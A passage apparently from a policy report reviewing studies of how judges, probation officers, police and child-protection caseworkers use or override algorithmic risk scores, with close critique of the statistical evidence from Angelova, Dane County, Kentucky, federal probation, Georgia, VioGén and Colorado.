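Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The standard error of the 90% estimate is six points, so the true share is probably between 78% and 100%. The same estimates appear in the abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version.

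They also compare the judges with a lottery that releases the same number of defendants at random. The judge in the example would beat a lottery. If the high scorers she detained were as risky as those she released, 170 of the 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if all were released, so a lottery would give a misconduct rate of 17%. In the real city, 69% of judges apparently did worse than a lottery.

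That figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be as low as about 40%. It also depends on an extrapolated estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released them all. The actual rate among released defendants was 15.9%. Since judges released 83% of defendants, the two rates imply that only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct, which would mean judges were jailing the safer people. That would be surprising, and the margin of error around the 14.7% is wide enough that the rate among the detained could instead be about 20%, which would mean judges detained somewhat riskier people.

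The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. So the finding doesn't seem to arise because judges tolerate missed court dates to concentrate on preventing serious crime. The city's tool is also fairly crude. A machine-learning model with the same inputs would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

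Studies of other judges support the same conclusion, though less strongly. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model. The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with a model in the cases where they made these mistakes clearly improved decisions, but whether it was better to replace them in all cases depended on one's policy views.

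All 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city had seen the algorithm's scores, so the study tests for complementarity. The typical judge did not predict better than the algorithm alone. The study does not show whether the scores helped, because the judges might have done even worse without them.

### What set the better judges apart

With 62 judges, luck alone would put a few ahead of the algorithm. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in her earlier cases was on average 0.69 points worse in her later ones. Judges therefore do differ in skill, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to reliably identify the good ones, which makes it hard to give discretion only to them.

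The researchers sorted the judges into two groups. Judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm were labeled low-skill, and everyone else was labeled high-skill, which could include a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse. On average, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the low-skill group and 1.5 points lower for the high-skill group. For these figures to average out at 2.4, the high-skill group must have handled roughly a fifth of all cases. Some of the gap is probably luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes they then compared.

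A judge's background did little to predict whether she was in the high-skill group. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree, a past as a prosecutor and the frequency of overrides made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group, but this is weak evidence because, when eight traits are tested, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

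The two groups also overrode the tool at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so the difference must lie mainly in how they used information that the tool lacks. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so they tended to have a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs and would have made better decisions by sticking to their usual pattern. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and his colleagues had already found that a model trained to copy judges' decisions was better at reducing crime than the judges.

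Angelova and colleagues identify some of the low-skill judges' mistakes. These judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither strongly predicts misconduct. They were easier on defendants with a charge of violence against an adult or a warning from a court officer, although both do predict misconduct. However, such habits explain little of the 3.5 points. The judges' consistent use of the tool's inputs accounts for 0.7 points, and adding the other facts in the report brings this to 1.0. The researchers found no pattern in the remaining 2.5 points. The same facts explain almost none of the high-skill judges' advantage.

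This is puzzling, because the researchers had most of the information the judges used. Judges in this city generally made up their minds from the report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Perhaps the good judges noticed details in the reports that the researchers' coding missed.

Some of the low-skill judges' inconsistency came from overreacting to recent events. After they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial at home, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. The crime was no evidence about the other defendants, and usually a different judge had released the person arrested for it. In a survey about how they set cash bail, low-skill judges gave more weight than high-skill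 judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

Better predictions may not entirely explain the high-skill judges' results. These judges ordered supervision about 13 percentage points more often than low-skill judges did, and drug or alcohol conditions about nine points more often, while low-skill judges demanded money about ten points more often. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate, and so appear to predict better in the comparison with the algorithm, even if she is no better at choosing whom to release.

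The low-skill judges do not seem to have sacrificed accuracy to reduce racial disparities. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct, and the more accurate judges tended to be among them.

### The Dane County trial

A court can test whether a risk score helps its judges by withholding it at random. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the Public Safety Assessment, the national tool whose cutoffs put too many people in jail in some places. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout of them only when the case number was even (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The printout also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise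 to return to court.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,891 of these cases, about 40% of the trial, and describes the results as interim. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues had reported how often the judge and the recommendation agreed.

| | Judge without the printout (943 cases) | Judge with the printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
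| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the recommendation was cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total disagreement | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The printout reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, more than chance would explain. It didn't make the judge stricter or more lenient overall, as each group had 705 signature bonds. Imai and colleagues saw hints that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

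Ben-Michael and colleagues test whether decisions improved by counting two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to somebody who then commits a new crime, and imposing cash bail on somebody who would have committed no new crime without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation lets them measure how the printout changed its frequency. Because cases were randomly assigned to have a printout or not, about the same share of people in both groups would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. If more of these people received signature bonds in one group, fewer of them in that group must have faced needless cash bail.

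Imai and colleagues' published counts, from a slightly earlier version of the data, show how this works. The share of defendants who received a signature bond and committed no new crime rose from 52.4% without the printout to 53.1% with it, so needless cash bail fell by 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Altogether, mistakes fell by about 1.7 points, but the margin of error is about seven points in either direction.

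The published analysis also adjusts for differences between defendants and finds no significant change in either kind of mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial reasonably powered and conclude that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a change of two or three points, about as much as the mid-Atlantic judges lost by overriding their tool.

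No group in the trial had its bail set by the recommendation alone, but the data still allow a partial comparison. In the 943 cases without a printout, the judge released 195 people on a signature when the recommendation was cash bail, and records show what those people did. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people when the recommendation was a signature bond, and nobody knows what they would have done if released on one. Following the recommendation could therefore have spared at most 89 people needless cash bail, but it would have imposed needless cash bail on everyone among the 195 who stayed out of trouble. That was very likely more than 89 people, since 70% of everyone released on a signature stayed out of trouble, so the recommendation would very likely have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

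Ben-Michael and colleagues confirm that the recommendation alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail, with no clear difference in the number of new crimes by people released on a signature. If needless cash bail is as bad as failing to require bail from someone who commits a new crime, the recommendation was clearly less accurate than the judge for non-white defendants, but it's unclear which was more accurate overall. The judge's decisions were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as the other mistake. The recommendation wasn't clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried. In the preprint, the recommendation also made significantly more mistakes than the judge when the outcome was a missed court date or a new violent crime.

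The researchers also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

### Why the two results differ

The most important difference is that the mid-Atlantic study gave the algorithm each judge's own release rate, while the Dane County study compared the judge with a stricter recommendation. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of the cases without a printout, while the judge required it in 25%. A stricter rule produces more needless bail even if it ranks defendants well. Matching the rates in Dane County would mean raising the tool's cutoff until it also recommended cash bail in 25% of cases. The judge might then do worse than the tool, much as the emergency doctors' advantage over a risk score came mostly from the score's badly chosen threshold. The Dane County result is evidence against the recommendation as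 the county had set it, but it doesn't show how well the judge predicts compared with the underlying scores.

The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, while Dane County used one developed from cases in many places. The Dane County judge probably had more private information too. She had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job and family, and prosecutors sometimes added details. In the mid-Atlantic city, prosecutors almost never attended and public defenders said little.

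Finally, Ben-Michael and colleagues treat the decisions as those of a single judge, with and without the printout, so the trial doesn't measure how judges vary. Even in the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten did better than the algorithm. The judge in Dane County could therefore do well even if most judges elsewhere do poorly.

### When a recommendation gives judges cover

Both studies assess judges by how well they predict, but judges may also care about who gets blamed when a released defendant commits a crime. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), the economist Alex Albright used a change of law in Kentucky to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The paper covers about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. Kentucky's tool gave each defendant 0 to 24 points, and a court officer could tell the judge over the phone whether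 the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began to recommend release without cash bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points, which meant everyone at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating the points stayed the same.

Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. It did not rise similarly among high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below the 14-point cutoff with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were 6.5 points more likely to avoid cash bail, partly because they were labeled "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 points, so the recommendation seems to have added about six points.

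The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change in their decisions. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Before the law, the label's effect there was about 80% as large as it was afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she estimates that the recommendation made judges 30% to 40% more likely to waive cash bail for defendants near the cutoff.

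If the recommendation worked only by informing judges about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Albright attributes the effect to protection from blame, since a judge who follows the recommendation can point to the law if the defendant commits a crime. The clearest evidence that information did not drive the effect comes from defendants with only minor charges and no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to recognize them as low-risk, but the share of these defendants released without cash bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

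Albright has no direct evidence that judges were thinking about blame, and there are other plausible explanations. Judges may have taken the law as an instruction from the legislature to be more lenient. They also had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges still required money bail from roughly half of the defendants the recommendation covered. Her study follows bail decisions and not misconduct, so it doesn't show whether the additional releases were good decisions.

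Fear of blame could also explain some of the mid-Atlantic results. Albright suggests that judges there may have become harsher after a violent crime because they feared public criticism. If so, some of the "low-skill" judges may have predicted as well as the others but worried more about blame. A tool that improved their predictions would help these judges little, but a recommendation that protected them from criticism might help more.

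Fear of blame, as well as the extra effort, could help explain why Allegheny County's hotline workers responded more to a mandatory flag than to a score. If they closed a flagged report and the child later came to harm, they would have been on record as overruling the tool. So if staff follow a recommendation more often than a score alone, their agency can't conclude that they find the tool's predictions more convincing.

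## Do overrides by probation, prison and police staff improve on the score?

Probation officers' overrides are easier to evaluate than bail judges'. The people they assess are already living in the community, so researchers can see who reoffends at every risk level, which makes selective labels much less of a problem. In most studies, officers' adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original levels. But a higher level brings closer supervision, which may prevent the offence the officer feared. Officers also often change a level for reasons other than prediction.

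### How a formal override works

*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes the procedure in United States federal probation, which is fairly typical. An officer scores each client on 15 items about criminal history, education and work, drug and alcohol use, social networks and attitudes. The total, from 0 to 18, places the client at low, low/moderate, moderate or high risk, and this level guides how intensively the officer supervises the client. The officer may then raise or lower the level if a supervisor approves.

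Under court policy, overrides should be rare and are of two kinds. Policy overrides are for clients with a sex offence, a pattern of violence, a severe mental illness, or a long criminal record at a young age. Any other override is discretionary, and the officer must justify it in writing.

Researchers usually evaluate overrides by comparing the AUC of the original risk levels with the AUC of the adjusted levels. An AUC of 0.67 means that, in pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, the reoffender has the higher risk level about 67% of the time, counting each tie as half. Ties are common because there are only four levels. If officers' changes add useful information, the AUC should go up.

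### What overrides did to accuracy

Much of the evidence comes from Canada, where staff use versions of the Level of Service Inventory, a questionnaire about criminal history and problems such as unemployment. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) found that staff changed the risk level of 35% of people convicted of sex crimes and 15% of other people. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) takes its name from Meehl's example. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) has the largest Canadian sample. In the United States, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) repeated the federal study with more than four times as many people, and also summarises the earlier research.

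| Study | People assessed | Levels changed | Direction | Prediction after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormith and colleagues, Canada | 26,150 | 16.5% | 90% raised | Worse |
| Guay and Parent, Canada | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% lowered | Worse |
| Orton and colleagues, Ontario | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% raised | Generally worse |
| Cohen and colleagues (2016), US federal | 58,524 | 9.4% | 98% raised | Arrests matched the original levels |
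| Cohen and colleagues (2020), US federal | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% raised | AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 |

The two federal studies share many cases, so the five results are not independent. The AUCs in the last row cover only the 27,480 people whose risk level an officer changed, so the effect on the whole caseload must have been much smaller. Results for young people are similar. In a small Canadian study from 2016, staff raised the risk level of 74% of young people with sex offences and 42% of the others, and lowered nobody's. These changes made the levels less predictive. In Ohio, staff changed the levels of 7% of 11,008 young people, and the loss of accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

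The 2016 federal study shows most clearly what went wrong. It followed people for a year and counted any new arrest except those for technical violations of supervision.

| Tool's level | Reoffended, level unchanged | Reoffended, raised to high | Monthly contacts, unchanged | Monthly contacts, raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
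| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| High | 32.0% | – | 3.3 | – |

Officers moved 1,272 people from low to high risk, but these people reoffended at almost the same rate as those who stayed at low risk. The changes doubled the share of clients at the highest level, from 5.7% to 11.4%, and so took up a good deal of officers' time.

Most of these changes reflected a policy more than individual judgement. The policy at the time recommended placing everyone with a sex offence at the highest level until the officer had assessed them thoroughly, and then lowering those who turned out to be less dangerous. In the 2020 data, 93% of the people with a sex-offence override ended up at "high". A level that nearly everyone shares can't separate those who reoffend from those who don't, and the AUC for this group fell from 0.66 to 0.51, which is almost chance. This is evidence against a blanket rule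 more than against officers' ability to recognise exceptions. The federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers now wait for a full background investigation before assigning a level.

Discretionary overrides are a better test of officers' judgement, and they did much less damage, lowering the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63. Among people with a discretionary override whom the tool had rated low/moderate, 20.6% reoffended within two years. The study's regression implies a rate of about 17% for similar people whom officers left at low/moderate, and about 27% for similar people at moderate. Officers seem to have been right, on average, that these clients were riskier than their score suggested, but the extra risk was only about a third of the difference between the two levels. The fraction was even smaller for clients whom the tool had rated low or moderate. Because the scale has only four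 levels, an officer with a slight but justified concern must either ignore it or overstate it.

The few downward changes look better. In the 2020 study, officers lowered 175 people to the low level, most of them from low/moderate, and 9.7% of them reoffended. That is much closer to the rate of about 7% for similar people who had been at low all along than to the 17% for low/moderate. Only 17 of the 175 reoffended, which is a small number to judge from, but the 2016 study also found that the few people moved down by officers reoffended roughly as often as others at their new level. An officer who lowers a level has to defend the decision if the client commits a crime, so perhaps officers do it only when they have strong evidence. That can't be true everywhere, since most of the changes in Guay and Parent's sample were downward and the changes still made prediction worse.

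### Why officers change a level

Officers' written reasons help to explain the results. Cohen and colleagues (2020) coded the reasons for 11,502 discretionary overrides. The most common was substance abuse, in 25% of cases, followed by mental health problems, failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence. More than half of the reasons were factors the tool already measured, such as drug use and criminal record. An officer who raises a client's level because of his drug problem is therefore usually counting it twice. The researchers suggest that officers knew these factors were in the score but thought they had too little weight. If so, the officers were disputing the formula's weights rather than adding information it lacked, and weights fitted to thousands of cases are likely to be better than those based on one officer's experience.

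Other reasons had little to do with risk. Officers mentioned electronic monitoring of the client's location in about 9% of cases, and some mentioned collecting fines. Both create more work for staff, and raising the level can reflect that. If an agency uses the level both to predict crime and to allocate staff time, an override can make it a worse prediction but a better guide to workload. An AUC can't show whether the agency gained or lost from such a change.

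Seriousness is the most important of these other considerations. An officer may accept that a man convicted of rape is unlikely to be arrested again, but still want to watch him closely because another rape would be so serious. An AUC for all arrests gives that crime the same weight as shoplifting. The 2016 study therefore also looked at arrests for violent crimes alone, including sexual assault. Among people the tool had rated low, 0.6% had such an arrest within a year, whether or not officers had raised them to high. The rate was 8.7% among people the tool itself had rated high. So the officers don't appear to have identified the people more likely to be arrested for violence either, although 0.6% of the raised group is only about eight people, and a year is a short time to observe rare crimes.

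An agency that cares about seriousness can measure it separately, which leaves officers less to adjust by hand. In mid-2017 the federal system added an assessment of violence to how it sets supervision levels. The studies here use assessments from before that change.

### When supervision changes the outcome

If an officer raises a client's level and the client then stays out of trouble, the officer may have been wrong about him, or the extra supervision may have worked. The federal data offer a way to check the second explanation. People whom officers had moved from low to high had about as many contacts with their officer as people the tool had rated high, and were more likely to receive treatment. If the two groups had been equally dangerous, supervision would have had to cut reoffending from 32% or more to 4% among those the officers moved while leaving it at 32% among those the tool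 rated high, which isn't credible. Supervision might have had a smaller effect, such as cutting a 6% risk to 4% among clients raised from low, but then it must have cancelled the extra risk almost exactly at each of the three levels.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) argue that supervision doesn't explain the results, because the overall reoffending rate for people with overrides was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. The matching rates don't support this conclusion, because both describe the same people after the same supervision and would be equal however much crime the supervision had prevented.

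*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in the US state of Georgia, gives the most favourable account of overrides. It uses records of more than 25,000 people released between 2013 and 2015. Georgia's tool scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends standard supervision up to 5, high supervision from 6 to 8 and specialised supervision above that. The analysis covers 8,352 people with scores next to a cutoff, and officers overrode the recommendation for 2,195 of them (26%). People supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be rearrested within three years than people for whom officers followed the tool. Supervising people less strictly than recommended made no detectable difference to rearrests, so these officers may have saved time without reducing safety.

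The paper interprets the first result as an effect of the officers' decisions, partly because the state assigned officers to parolees at random. But the study compares parolees whose supervision the officers increased with parolees for whom they followed the tool. It adjusts for recorded differences, but the officers did not choose at random whom to supervise more strictly. Random assignment would help greatly if the study compared the clients of strict officers with those of lenient ones, much as the bail study in the mid-Atlantic city used differences between judges.

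Assamidanov and Powell reply that officers were stricter with people who had more violent records, so any bias should make the estimated benefit too small. But these people were also slightly older, had fewer arrests for drug and property offences, and were less likely to have been in prison for a property offence (23%, against 35% of those for whom officers followed the tool). People with a record of theft or drug offences tend to be arrested again more often than those with a record of violence, so the group under stricter supervision may have had a lower risk of arrest from the start. Consistent with this, the estimated benefit shrank from 8 points to 6 when the researchers adjusted for criminal history.

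The same reoffending rates can be read as evidence for or against the officers' overrides. Among people near a cutoff for whom the tool recommended high supervision, 56% of those whom officers moved to specialised supervision reoffended, compared with 63% of those who stayed at high. By the AUC method, the officers predicted badly, because the people they treated as more dangerous reoffended less. Assamidanov and Powell count the lower rate as a success. Which interpretation is right depends on how often the people who were moved would have reoffended under high supervision, and neither method measures that.

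Even if stricter supervision caused the whole reduction, that would not show that the officers chose the right people. Perhaps anybody near the cutoff would have benefited as much, in which case the state should move the cutoff or hire more officers. An agency could test whether officers' discretion adds anything by approving a random half of the overrides they propose in borderline cases, and comparing the benefit with that of stricter supervision for randomly chosen parolees.

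### Two Spanish systems and their low override rates

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Until a recent reform it had five levels, from "no apreciado" (no risk detected) through low, medium and high to extreme. Each level has its own police measures, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad, Spain's equality ministry. At the lowest levels officers check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic level in 95% of cases, although they could raise it. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and concludes that the police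 are leaving the decision to an algorithm.

A low override rate can't support that conclusion by itself. If the system assigns the right level in 95% of cases, officers who correct the other 5% have the same override rate as officers who do harm by changing 5% of levels at random. Officers also answer the system's questions, so their judgement shapes the level before they decide whether to keep it. Some may choose their answers to get the level they want. Cohen and colleagues (2020) warn that American probation officers could do this if their agency banned overrides. Changing a level also usually takes effort, such as writing a justification, and an officer with doubts may decide it isn't worth it.

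Agreement with a tool also doesn't show that people are paying attention to it. The Pennsylvania sentencing tool that judges ignored recommends "Additional Information", usually a background report, for defendants at low or high risk. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, judges ignored it partly because counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports. In a county where judges order one for nearly every defendant, their decisions would match almost all of these recommendations even if they never read them.

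The same caution applies to RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to assess risks such as violent reoffending. Staff can also change the risk level it computes, but we can learn little from how rarely they do so without knowing how the changed and unchanged cases turned out.

Outsiders can't make that comparison for VioGén. The Spanish government has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works and has refused an outside audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Better data would not fully settle the question, because police protection is meant to prevent the violence that the system predicts. If a woman at high risk comes to no harm, the alarm button may have prevented the violence.

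Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes an override that came before a court. A woman had reported her husband to the Civil Guard and asked for a protection order. The algorithm rated her risk as low, and the officers lowered it to "no apreciado" without making further inquiries. In September 2020 Spain's National High Court held the Interior Ministry liable for protecting her inadequately. The officers used their discretion without any new information to justify it, which shows how little we can learn about the remaining 5% from a 95% rate.

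The Interior Ministry's security secretariat introduced a new protocol in January 2025 through *Instrucción 1/2025*. The accompanying reform, VioGén 2, abolishes the "no apreciado" level, El Periódico de Ceuta reports in *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*. Officers can therefore no longer lower a case to that level.

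## Can caseworkers with a score beat both caseworkers and the score alone?

A randomised trial can show whether a score helps staff even when their decisions affect the outcome it predicts, as they do with police protection in Spain. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran such a trial at a child protection agency in Colorado for their paper *Better Together?*. They conclude that the workers and the score together did better than either would have done alone. They have reasonably good evidence that the score helped the workers, but much weaker evidence that the workers improved on the score.

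### How the trial worked

Teams of mostly four to six workers at the agency read new reports of abuse or neglect, look up each family's records and decide together whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams could consult a tool that gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance of removal from home within two years. The estimated chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20.

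The model used several hundred facts about the household, mostly past contact with child protection, and workers could look up nearly all of them. It didn't use the new report. Training examples showed workers why they shouldn't decide by the score alone. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and a long history doesn't justify an investigation if the new allegation isn't abuse or neglect.

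The tool showed scores for about half of the families, chosen at random, and no scores for the rest. A family that was reported again stayed in its group. Workers did not have to use the tool, but they wrote down a score in 73% of the cases where they could see one, so they consulted the tool at least that often. The analysis covers 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. Grimon and Mills left out about a third of the children in the trial, for example because a sibling was already taking part or because a coding error had overwritten the family's group assignment.

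The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records. This is a major advantage over the Allegheny County research, which judged investigations largely by the agency's own later decisions. A doctor who treats a child's broken arm has no reason to know what score a team saw months earlier. They excluded the first 30 days after each report because an investigator may send a child to a doctor for a problem that predates the report.

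Because all the scores were genuine, the trial tests whether a score helps workers, but not whether they would notice a wrong one like those in the Allegheny glitch.

### What happened to the children

The table shows hospital visits per 100 children. The 95% intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Type of visit | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
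| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 to +1.5 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 | −7.1 to +0.3 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 | −4.9 to +1.7 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 | −6.9 to +0.1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.2 to +0.2 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |

Injury visits fell by 21%, but the interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%. The 29% fall in the abstract seems to come from the children reported in the first year. The researchers could follow these children for longer but had not planned to analyse them separately.

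Visits fell in all six categories, though each fall could be due to chance. Grimon and Mills combined the categories into a harm index that weights them equally. They measure it in standard deviations, based on how much the children in the group without scores differed from one another. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score (95% interval 0.001 to 0.099). Children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than those who did not, a difference about nine times the effect of seeing the score.

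The researchers had chosen the six categories in advance, but not how to combine them. Most of the alternatives they tried gave similar results. The least favourable, a count that includes each relevant visit once, fell by 13%, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

Much of the effect comes from a few dozen children. The researchers looked at the 1% of children with the highest harm index, who were between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above the mean. The published shares imply that about 31 of them were in the group without scores and 16 in the group with scores. If these children averaged six standard deviations above the mean, this difference would account for the whole fall in the index. These are the children an agency most wants to protect, and a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. But the researchers had not planned this comparison,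 and a result that depends on so few children could easily be smaller in another county.

Other explanations for the fall look unlikely. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families were apparently not staying away from hospitals. Adjusting for earlier visits and other differences between the groups reduced the estimate only from 0.050 to 0.046. The tool failed to display a score for 11% of the children in the score group when workers tried to look it up, and these children did no better than those in the other group. Grimon and Mills find this reassuring, but with so few of these children, an effect as large as the main one could have gone undetected.

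The score didn't make the agency investigate more families. The estimated difference in the investigation rate was 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. Re-reports and removals from home didn't clearly change either, although the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

### How certain are the results for different groups?

According to the abstract, the score reduced harm "especially for disadvantaged groups". Without the score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps had a higher harm index than other children. All four gaps were smaller when teams could see the score.

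| Group compared with all other children | Children in the group | Gap without the score | Change in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | −0.97 to +0.51 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | −0.37 to +0.07 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 to +0.01 |
| On food stamps | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.15 to +0.03 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that the four changes were highly significant when tested together, but Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a command in their statistical software. They still argue that a large worsening is unlikely for Hispanic children, girls and poor children, and the intervals support this. For Black children, the data are compatible with the gap disappearing or more than doubling.

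The finding about investigations of Black children is stronger but depends on even fewer cases. Among children with below-average scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children in the main regression. With the tool, this gap fell by 40 points (95% interval 5 to 75). But the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children, and even fewer separate decisions, because siblings always share one. The change was no longer significant in the preregistered analysis, which treats the score as a continuous scale, or when the researchers added hospital records of race. Across all scores, the gap fell by 13 points, give or take 21.

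### Better choices without more visits to high scorers

Without the tool, workers investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate, even though high scorers suffered more harm later. The tool hardly changed this, although one would expect a risk score to help by sending more investigators to children with high scores.

However, workers who had the score chose different children to investigate. Among children who scored 20 and whose reports workers closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team didn't have the score, but only 0.1 above when it did. Teams with the score investigated about as many children who scored 20 as before, but seem to have left fewer of the endangered ones without a visit.

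The same pattern appeared across all scores. Among children whose reports workers closed, the harm index was 0.06 lower if the team had seen the score. Nobody investigated these children at that point, so the difference must come from which reports the workers chose to close. Among children who were investigated, investigators recorded an injury for 11% if the team had seen the score and 6% if it had not. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves. The difference in the harm index could just about be chance, while the difference in injuries is clearer.

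Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving attention. Piecing together a family's history from scattered records takes effort, and a team that sees the history summed up in one number can think harder about the new allegation. They also suggest that workers considered both how much danger a child was in and how much good a visit would do. Many high-scoring children already had an open case, and within the previous year the agency had investigated 30% of those with the highest score, so another investigation might add little.

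Two invented families show the difference. The Millers have a score of 19. The agency has investigated them three times, most recently four months ago, and a caseworker already visits every week. A teacher now reports that their son came to school in dirty clothes. The Coles have a score of 4 because they have never had contact with the agency. A nurse reports bruises on their two-year-old and says the mother's new boyfriend looks after the child while the mother works.

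Suppose that of 100 children in families like the Millers, 30 would be seriously injured without another investigation and 29 with one. Of 100 children in families like the Coles, 12 would be seriously injured without an investigation and four with one. The Millers' son is in more danger, so a perfectly accurate risk score would rank him higher. But investigating families like the Coles prevents eight times as many injuries, so a team with time for one visit should go to the Coles.

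The trial doesn't show that workers reasoned this way, only that the children they left alone were in less danger and the children they investigated had more injuries. This suggests that workers became better at recognising danger. To find out whether they also became better at recognising who would benefit from an investigation, an agency would have to decide at random whether to investigate some of the children.

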